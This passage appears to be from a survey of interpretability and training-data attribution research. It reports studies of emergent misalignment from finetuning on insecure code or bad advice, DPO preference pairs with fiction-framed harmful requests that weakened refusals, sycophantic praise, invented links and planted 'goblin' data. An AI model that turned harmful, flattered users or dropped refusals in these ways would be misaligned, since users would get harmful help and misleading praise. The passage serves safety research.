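Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using four finetuning datasets. Half of each was harmless, and the other half contained objectionable opinions, poor medical advice, insecure code or faulty mathematics, depending on the dataset. Finetuning on such narrow material can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which is called *emergent misalignment*. The team ranked the examples with each method, retrained the models without the most influential examples or with only those, and had a language model rate the results for "evil" or sycophancy.

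Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset and for both traits. A small part of the data could account for much of the effect. Training Qwen on the full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training it only on the most influential examples produced a score around ten times as high.

The shortcuts worked well when the finetuning data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. On faulty mathematics, the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. This kind of failure is expected given the assumption about $J(x)J(z)^\top$, because solving a maths problem has little in common with answering the questions that reveal an evil persona.

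| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | — |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 1.0× |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 8.2× |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 20.4× |

These times exclude calculating the inverse Hessian, which only the two slower methods need, so the real gains are larger. Generating the model's own answers takes most of the time for the projection difference.

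Kowal and colleagues also used SAE features to group the training examples by content. In one case, a finetuned model had given violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The ordinary influence function favoured groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence favoured groups about criminality, conspiracy theories and slavery, which are closer to the trait. This is a single example, but removing data by group also had a stronger effect on the trait when the groups were selected using Concept Influence.

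Their most practical test used OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. Finetuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Finetuning only on the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The simplest method worked best here, although these evil scores are all low on a scale of 0 to 100.

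### Predicting changes before training

Concept Influence and the probe both require someone to name a behaviour first. In June 2026 Goodfire published a method for listing likely behaviour changes from the preference data alone, before DPO training begins. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* summarises the method for developers, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full.

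The researchers finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's instruction examples and trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the finetuned model's activations. They ran 259,842 of Dolci's preference pairs through the model and recorded which features were active in each answer. Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they combined features that tend to be active together into 814 groups.

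They also sorted the training pairs into 512 clusters by which features appeared in either answer, ignoring whether that answer was chosen or rejected. Using that information would have built the preferences into the clusters and made the next step circular.

For each pair $i$ and feature group $m$, they then calculated

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|m|}\sum_{g\in m}\left(\mathbf{1}[c_{i,g}>0.01]-\mathbf{1}[r_{i,g}>0.01]\right)$$

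where $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ are the shares of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers on which feature $g$ is active. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The prediction for a cluster is the average of $u$ inside it minus the average outside it.

Suppose a group contains four features for refusing. If three of them are active in a rejected answer and none in the chosen one, $u$ is −0.75 for that pair. If a cluster of prompts about crime fiction averages −0.75 and the other pairs average −0.05, the difference is −0.70, and DPO should make the model refuse such prompts less often. Subtracting the average of the other pairs removes effects found throughout the dataset, such as chosen answers being longer. Bhalla and colleagues also split the data in half and kept only the predictions that had the same sign in both halves.

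To test the predictions, the researchers trained the model with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The predicted changes in feature groups accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes ($R^2$ = 0.9). A second version of the method, which starts from particular kinds of prompt instead of features, had an $R^2$ of 0.58. Its clusters often contain only about 0.1% of the data, so a single cluster may have little effect on the model.

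The summary for developers gives only the 0.9 figure, which applies to broad changes, such as those in formatting and refusals. The most surprising discoveries came from the less accurate version. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so neither figure measures how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

### A safety problem with a traceable source

One prediction was that training on Dolci would weaken refusals. In many of the pairs responsible, the prompt presented a harmful request as fiction, the chosen answer complied, and the rejected answer refused. Bhalla and colleagues tested the prediction on four models. The table gives the average rate of harmful responses across several safety tests.

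| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO without 5% of pairs | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Tulu 3 70B is an Ai2 model built on Llama 3.1 and trained on a different preference dataset. For the fourth column, the team removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer looked most like a refusal compared with the chosen one. This returned every model to at least its level before DPO and preserved most of the gain in general ability. Those pairs therefore helped cause the weaker refusals in all four models. The team chose the best of several settings for the two smallest models, which may make their results look better than they should, but did not do so for the 32-billion-parameter model.

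*Reward shaping* leaves the data intact and changes the loss to

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\Delta + \lambda(s^+ - s^-)\right)$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ measure how strongly the chosen and rejected answers resemble refusals, and $\lambda$ is negative. If the chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses, the extra term is positive, and the loss is already low before the model has learned anything. With an extra term of 3, such a pair has about a tenth of its normal effect at the start of training. A pair with the opposite pattern, and so an extra term of −3, has almost twice its normal effect.

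Reward shaping can therefore strengthen refusals beyond what a model would learn from the original data, so it is useful for fixing the problem but a poor test of where the problem came from. It can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Olmo 3 7B complied with 98% of harmless test requests after ordinary DPO, 93% after DPO without the 5% of pairs, and 80% after reward shaping.

### When removing the suspect pairs changes little

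The version of the method that starts from prompts pointed to four narrower behaviours, all of which became more common after DPO. One, which few developers would have thought to test for, was writing comic fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. In the preference pairs for this behaviour, the chosen answer tells the story and the rejected one declines.

| Behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B | Before DPO | After DPO | Best result with pairs removed | Best result with reward shaping |
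|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented web addresses in 100 answers on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |
| Praising nonsensical physics questions (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | — | 1.80 |
| Typical elements of the pond stories (1–7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | — |

Removing the suspect pairs had little effect here. Bhalla and colleagues removed 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers contained links, but this undid only about 15% of the increase in web addresses. Even so, this was the only statistically significant improvement among the four behaviours. For the pond stories, removing the whole cluster of prompts (0.3% of the dataset) left the score slightly higher than after ordinary DPO.

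The method had found data statistically associated with these behaviours but had not shown that the data caused them. Retraining showed that the pond stories in Dolci's preference pairs were not essential for the model to write such stories. The team found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the instruction data that Olmo models are trained on before DPO. They suggest that DPO then strengthened the behaviour through other, related pairs. If so, deleting the stories from both stages might remove the behaviour, but the team reports deletions only from the preference data.

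Goodfire acknowledges that it could only partly repair the invented links and the praise for bad physics. To support the method, it cites a test in which the team rewrote about 5% of the training examples to mention goblins. The model then brought up goblins in about half of its answers on benchmark tasks, and four interventions reduced the rate. But according to Bhalla and colleagues, the team had calculated a direction for goblins in advance from specially written examples. The test is therefore better evidence that the team can suppress a known behaviour than that it can discover an unknown one.

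### Did this work need a fully open model?

According to Ai2's *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack* (2026), Goodfire describes fully open systems as necessary "model organisms" for safety research. The term comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies or mice because they can control and repeat the experiments. Leon Bergen of Goodfire similarly explains that because the Olmo pipeline is reproducible from end to end, the team could change one component and compare the result with Ai2's official checkpoints.

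The experiments did not need open pretraining data. The team measured both $R^2$ figures and all four narrow behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, whose pretraining data Meta has not published. This required Llama's weights, Dolci's instruction and preference data, and a training recipe. The safety tests on the Olmo models started from Ai2's published checkpoints and changed only the DPO stage. Xiao and Aranguri studied a fully open model but used only its preference data and the checkpoints from immediately before and after DPO. Kowal and colleagues supplied their own finetuning data for models whose pretraining data is closed.

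Training on Dolci weakened refusals in both Olmo and Llama models, which have different pretraining data, so the cause is unlikely to be something peculiar to Olmo's pretraining corpus.

All the DPO studies needed the individual chosen and rejected answers, which developers of open-weight models rarely publish. Without these answers, Goodfire could still have measured the increase in harmful responses, but it couldn't have found the pairs behind it or retrained the model with those pairs removed. Only the open post-training data in the release can therefore accurately be called necessary.

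Following one of these behaviours further back would involve the pretraining data. The pond stories can be traced from the preference data to the instruction data, and an Olmo researcher could continue the search into the midtraining and pretraining data. With Llama, a researcher could test whether the base model already tends to write such stories, but could not search the data it was trained on.

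## What can be learned without the training data

Goodfire's experiments on Llama needed post-training data but no pretraining data. Researchers can learn quite a lot about a model even when its developers have published none of its training text, though usually not where its features came from.

### Other text in place of the corpus

To find out what a feature responds to, researchers need the weights and some text to run through the model. The text can come from anywhere. *RAVEL* (2024), for example, trains an SAE for Llama 2 7B on sentences from Wikipedia.

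The choice of text can change what a neuron appears to respond to, though. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked at which ones activated a given neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia sentences began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one collection would have labelled the neuron confidently but incompletely. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron they examined.

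"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" reports clear patterns for 27 of 33 random directions, about the same share as for neurons (20 of 25). Sentences from each text collection sit in their own region of BERT's activations, and neighbouring sentences tend to be alike, so the sentences that score highest in any direction can seem to share a meaning. Access to the training data would not have prevented this, because BERT was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of novels that the paper also used. The remedy is to examine each direction with several kinds of text.

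SAEs have a similar problem. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares how well two SAEs for the same small Qwen chat model, one trained on the Pile and the other on chatbot conversations, could reconstruct a known direction for refusing requests. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to do better than a single feature from the conversation SAE. The choice of text mattered more than whether the activations came from the chat model or its base model. There was only one SAE per dataset, so chance may explain some of the gap. Still, a feature may seem to be missing from a model only because it was missing from the text researchers used to train the SAE.

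Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tried to avoid using outside text. They gave each model only a start-of-text marker, let it write, and trained SAEs on the result. For Pythia 2.8B, SAEs with different seeds shared 29% of their features when trained this way, compared with 13–22% when trained on instruction datasets, which were unlike the base model's training data. But ordinary web text worked about as well. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shared proportion was 10.7% with the Pile, 9.4% with another web corpus and 9.1% with the model's own text. Public web text is therefore probably good enough to describe the features of most models.

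Finding text that activates a model's features cannot show what formed them. A feature for Texas will respond to an article about Dallas published after training ended. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) proposes using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to learn about the training corpus. A feature for court citations suggests that the corpus contained many of them, but it doesn't identify any particular document. Merullo and colleagues' predictions of word counts from a model's weights don't identify particular documents either.

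### Testing whether a text was in the training data

*Membership inference* tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether its developers trained it on a given text. Most methods rely on the fact that models predict familiar text better. Some text is easy to predict anyway, so one of the oldest methods, Zlib, divides the model's loss by the size of the text after ordinary file compression:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{-\log p(x)}{\text{compressed size of } x}$$

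Suppose a repetitive list has a loss of 200 and compresses to 400 bits, while an original paragraph has a loss of 300 and compresses to 1,000 bits. Dividing loss by compressed size gives a score of 0.5 for the list and 0.3 for the paragraph. The paragraph is more likely to have been in the training data, because the model predicts it unusually well for such varied text.

Researchers usually report a method's *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

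In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured what a very strong method could achieve. They trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters on random halves of a pool of web text, so that about half the models had seen any given passage. To test a passage, they compared the target model's loss with the losses of 128 other models, only some of which had seen it. When they trained the targets in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was only 0.553. Repetition made detection easier. Two passes through half the data raised the AUC for a small model from 0.620 to 0.744.

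Outsiders can't use this method on a leading closed model because they would have to train many models of similar size on similar data, which they do not have. They are left with simpler methods such as Zlib. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of these on OLMo 2. It used infini-gram to exclude comparison texts that overlapped too much with the training data, and matched the comparison texts to the training texts in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. The best AUC was 0.68, reached by Zlib and one other method.

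The average hides large differences between kinds of text. The table gives the average AUC of the more effective methods.

| Text | AUC |
|---|---|
| Worked solutions to school mathematics problems (post-training) | 0.90 |
| School mathematics problems (midtraining) | 0.88 |
| Java code | 0.64 |
| Web pages | 0.62 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 0.57 |
| Academic papers | 0.50 |

Membership inference can therefore be quite informative about purpose-built mathematics exercises, but it is no better than guessing for academic papers. The web page figure is also too low for finding sources among billions of candidates. Suppose a method flags 20% of the pages that were in the training data and 5% of those that were not, and that one candidate page in a hundred was in the data. Out of 10,000 candidates, it would correctly flag 20 pages and wrongly flag 495.

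Earlier studies often reported AUCs of around 0.8, but many of them used texts written after the model's training ended as the comparison group. A method can then do well by detecting newer topics and vocabulary. When Shi and colleagues deliberately stopped matching the two groups, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUC of one simple method by 0.29 and lowered Zlib's by 0.31. With a closed model, nobody outside the company can check that the comparison texts were absent from the training data. Methods meant to replace open data therefore have to be tested on models whose training data is open. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) has to sort texts by date for Llama 2, but for Olmo 3 it can use the training data itself, Dolma 3.

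Testing for a whole collection may be more practical. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes how *dataset inference* combines many weak scores, which could show that a developer used a newspaper's archive even if no single article gives a clear result. Researchers would still need similar articles that the model had not seen for comparison. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found that some closed models reproduce long passages from books almost word for word. These passages are much stronger evidence that the books were in the training data.

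Even a perfect membership test would establish only a textual source. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) also points out that a text that was never in the corpus may overlap heavily with one that was, so it would be unclear what counts as a "member".

### Estimating the data mix from the tokenizer

Developers who keep their training data private often publish the *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Mixture Inference* that a tokenizer reveals the proportions of different kinds of text in the data used to build it.

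Most tokenizers start with single bytes, which for English text are single characters. The program that builds the tokenizer finds the most frequent adjacent pair in its training text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats. The published list of merges therefore records which pair was most common at each step.

Suppose "th" occurs 30 times per thousand characters in English and 8 times in Python code, while "se" occurs 9 times in English and 30 times in Python. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, then "th" must have been at least as common as "se" in the whole mix. With $\alpha$ for the share of English,

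$$30\alpha + 8(1-\alpha) \ge 9\alpha + 30(1-\alpha), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha \ge \tfrac{22}{43} \approx 0.51$$

English must have made up at least 51% of the text. Other merges set further lower and upper limits, and thousands of them together narrow the estimate to a small range. Hayase and colleagues' samples of English and Python only approximate the developer's, so they look for the shares that violate these limits the least.

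"Data Mixture Inference" estimates the mix of text used to train a tokenizer from the tokenizer itself. On tokenizers built for testing, its estimates were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points for mixes of five languages and about 1.3 points for mixes of five kinds of English text, such as books and academic papers. It also estimates that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that about 60% of the text used to train Claude's was code.

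Developers may build a tokenizer from different text than they use for pretraining, or copy one from another company. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer come from GPT-3.5's, so the estimate for Llama 3 (48% non-English) covers only the merges that Meta added. At best, the method describes a feature's source in rough statistical terms. It might help explain why one model has more features for Korean than another, but it cannot show how often two names occur together in the training data.

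### Planting the source

Researchers can also create a source by finetuning an open-weight model on examples they have written. They know exactly what the new data was and can train a second copy without it for comparison. Kowal and colleagues did this with bad medical advice and insecure code, and Goodfire did it with goblins. Planted examples are especially useful for testing attribution methods because researchers know the right answer in advance.

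Planted examples are less useful for learning how features normally form. Goodfire's goblin examples were concentrated in a small dataset, whereas examples of a natural topic may be spread thinly over trillions of tokens. Planted examples also come at the end of training, when the model already has most of its features. Llama had surely learned about goblins during pretraining, so finetuning may only have made an existing feature activate more often.

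Invented facts avoid part of this problem. If researchers make up a country and its capital and finetune a model on sentences about them, the model must have learned the link between the two names from those sentences. But whatever the model uses to answer questions about capitals in general still came from pretraining. To introduce the source of that mechanism themselves, the researchers would also have to control pretraining, as Şahin and colleagues did when they trained a model without rewarding it for copying.

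### Access without publication

Developers can trace their own models to the training data without publishing that data, as Grosse and colleagues did at Anthropic. This is the only way to trace a feature in a closed model to particular pretraining documents. Outsiders can check the mathematics of such a study and test the method on an open model, but they have to trust the developer about which documents ranked highest and which others it searched.

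A developer could instead let outsiders query a private index. Guide Labs, which builds interpretable language models, has an index of about 11 billion passages for its model Steerling-8B. However, according to *Steerling*, the documentation for the public software, the release does not directly support tracing outputs to training data, and anyone interested should contact the company.

If a private index returned a web page, outsiders could confirm that the page exists and contains the passage. They could not check a search that found nothing, because they would not know whether the index was complete. This is a serious loss, because a search of open data is most conclusive when it finds nothing. Outsiders also could not check counts, or whether the model was trained on everything in the index.

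A developer could partly address this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the corpus when it releases the model, so that others could detect any later change to the index. An independent auditor with access to the saved checkpoints and batches could then recompute some training steps to confirm that the developer used that corpus.

A team can also share the results of a retraining test without sharing the data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models. Outsiders have to rely on the team's account of what the removed documents contained, but they can examine the models themselves, which is much more than a private influence study allows.

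### Models built to report their sources

Guide Labs designed Steerling-8B so that people could trace its outputs to concepts and training text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. Just before the model chooses a word, a "concept module" splits its activations into

$$\bar{h} = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

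Each $K_i$ is the direction of one of about 33,700 named concepts, and $k_i$ is how active that concept is, from 0 to 1. The $U_j$ are about 101,000 other directions that the model learned without names, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the final layer is linear, each concept contributes separately to the score of every possible word. If a genetics concept raises the score of "enzyme" by 4 when fully active, it raises it by 2 at an activation of 0.5. The named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of these contributions.

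The named concepts have an unusually clear origin. Before training, another model labelled every passage in the corpus with the concepts it contained, and Steerling learned to predict the labels. It therefore learned to use a particular direction for genetics from the passages labelled "genetics". Those passages are closer to a feature's source than anything researchers can usually get from a finished model. The labels don't show where the unnamed concepts came from, or how the earlier layers that first recognise a text's subject learned to do so.

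Steerling uses a separate system to link an output to training text. The system averages the activations over a passage the model has written, and a small network converts the average into the format of a text-search model. The system then returns the stored passages with the most similar vectors. To test the index, Madsen and colleagues searched for 1,000 passages that were already in it, and the right passage was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This confirms that the search works, but it does not test whether the passages it finds influenced the model.

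Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and call their method a proxy for influence. They do not estimate the effect of removing a training example, because computing the inverse Hessian would be intractable at their scale. The company, Guide Labs, went further in its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), and promised to trace outputs to the training data that "drove" them. Its later page, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, refers more accurately to the data that an output "most resembles".

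Most of Steerling's training data is public in some form. Madsen and colleagues list the datasets and the number of tokens from each, including the filtered web corpus Nemotron-CC-HQ and several collections that OLMo 2 also used. Outsiders can search those datasets for a sentence, but they can't reconstruct the batches or repeat the training because the public software only runs the model and doesn't include the training code. Because Steerling uses one of OpenAI's tokenizers, the method of Hayase and colleagues would reveal OpenAI's data mix instead of Guide Labs'.

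Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, tie predictions to training text more directly. Their model, PRISM, has a set of learned directions called *prototypes*. At each position, it selects the few prototypes most similar to its final activations, and calculates the scores of all possible next tokens as

$$\ell = Wr + \sum_i a_i\,(W p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is a prototype, $a_i$ is its similarity to the activations, $r$ is the part of the activations that the prototypes do not capture, and $W$ is the final layer.

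This resembles an SAE so far, except that training also pulls each prototype towards the nearest real example in the batch, and each example towards its nearest prototype. Every prototype therefore ends up in the middle of a group of similar training contexts. When a model trained on children's stories completes "it can be fixed with a little" with "glue" or "patience", a reader can see which prototypes made each word more likely and which training contexts lie near them. Estimating influence with the prototypes is also about 500 times faster than with standard gradient methods that use the same amount of memory.

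Ley and colleagues trained PRISM models with between 130 million and 1.6 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens. The models matched ordinary models of the same size or came within 2.5 percentage points on average. But the prototypes explain only the last step of a prediction, and an ordinary network still computes everything before it. Showing that a prototype depends on the contexts near it would also require a retraining test.

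Both designs still require access to the training data, because a list of sources is only useful to someone who can read them. They also cannot help with models already trained in the ordinary way.

### Do findings carry over to closed models?

The most serious objection to relying on fully open models is that they are smaller and less capable than the leading closed ones. Features in the two kinds of model may have different origins, since a closed model may have learned from private data, far more synthetic text or much longer reinforcement learning. A closed model may also have features for abilities that no OLMo model has, and nobody can trace those features in OLMo.

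Some evidence suggests that findings carry over between models. Training on Dolci weakened refusals in Llama as well as Olmo, and templates that Chen, Luo and Pan derived from the smallest Pythia model also sped up induction heads in a Pythia model eleven times its size. Shi and colleagues found that their results for OLMo 2 also held for Olmo 3 and two other model families. However, none of these models is closed, and Shi and colleagues could not have tested a closed model, because their test required knowing what was in the training data.

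However, Grosse and colleagues found more abstract kinds of influence in larger models, so a study of a small open model could be misleading about what influences a large one. Matching individual features between models is also difficult. Paulo and Belrose found that even SAEs trained on the same model often learn different features, so failing to find an OLMo feature in another model is only weak evidence that the other model lacks it.

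How well a finding from an open model applies to closed models probably depends on the kind of source. Every large corpus contains a lot of repetition, so induction heads probably have a similar origin in closed models. A behavior that comes from a few thousand preference pairs in Dolci is much less likely to have the same source in another model.

Researchers can test some of this without seeing the closed model's data. Suppose counts from OLMo 2's corpus confirmed that its tendency to treat "thinks" as a sign of a mistaken belief reflects ordinary usage. Other models trained on ordinary English should then make the same error, and anyone can use Kouwenhoven and colleagues' stories to test a closed model for it. If the closed model made the error, that would support a common origin. If it didn't, its training data might be different, or it might be a stronger model that had learned to overcome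 the bias.

For general questions about how training data shapes features, a result on a weaker model that others can check is usually more useful than an uncheckable result on a stronger one. Attribution methods are still unreliable, and outsiders have found mistakes in open releases that the developers missed, such as the test puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Similar mistakes in a private study could go unnoticed for years. But for explaining why a particular closed model behaves dangerously, its developer's own search is more useful, even if nobody else can verify it, because the documents responsible may not be in any public corpus.
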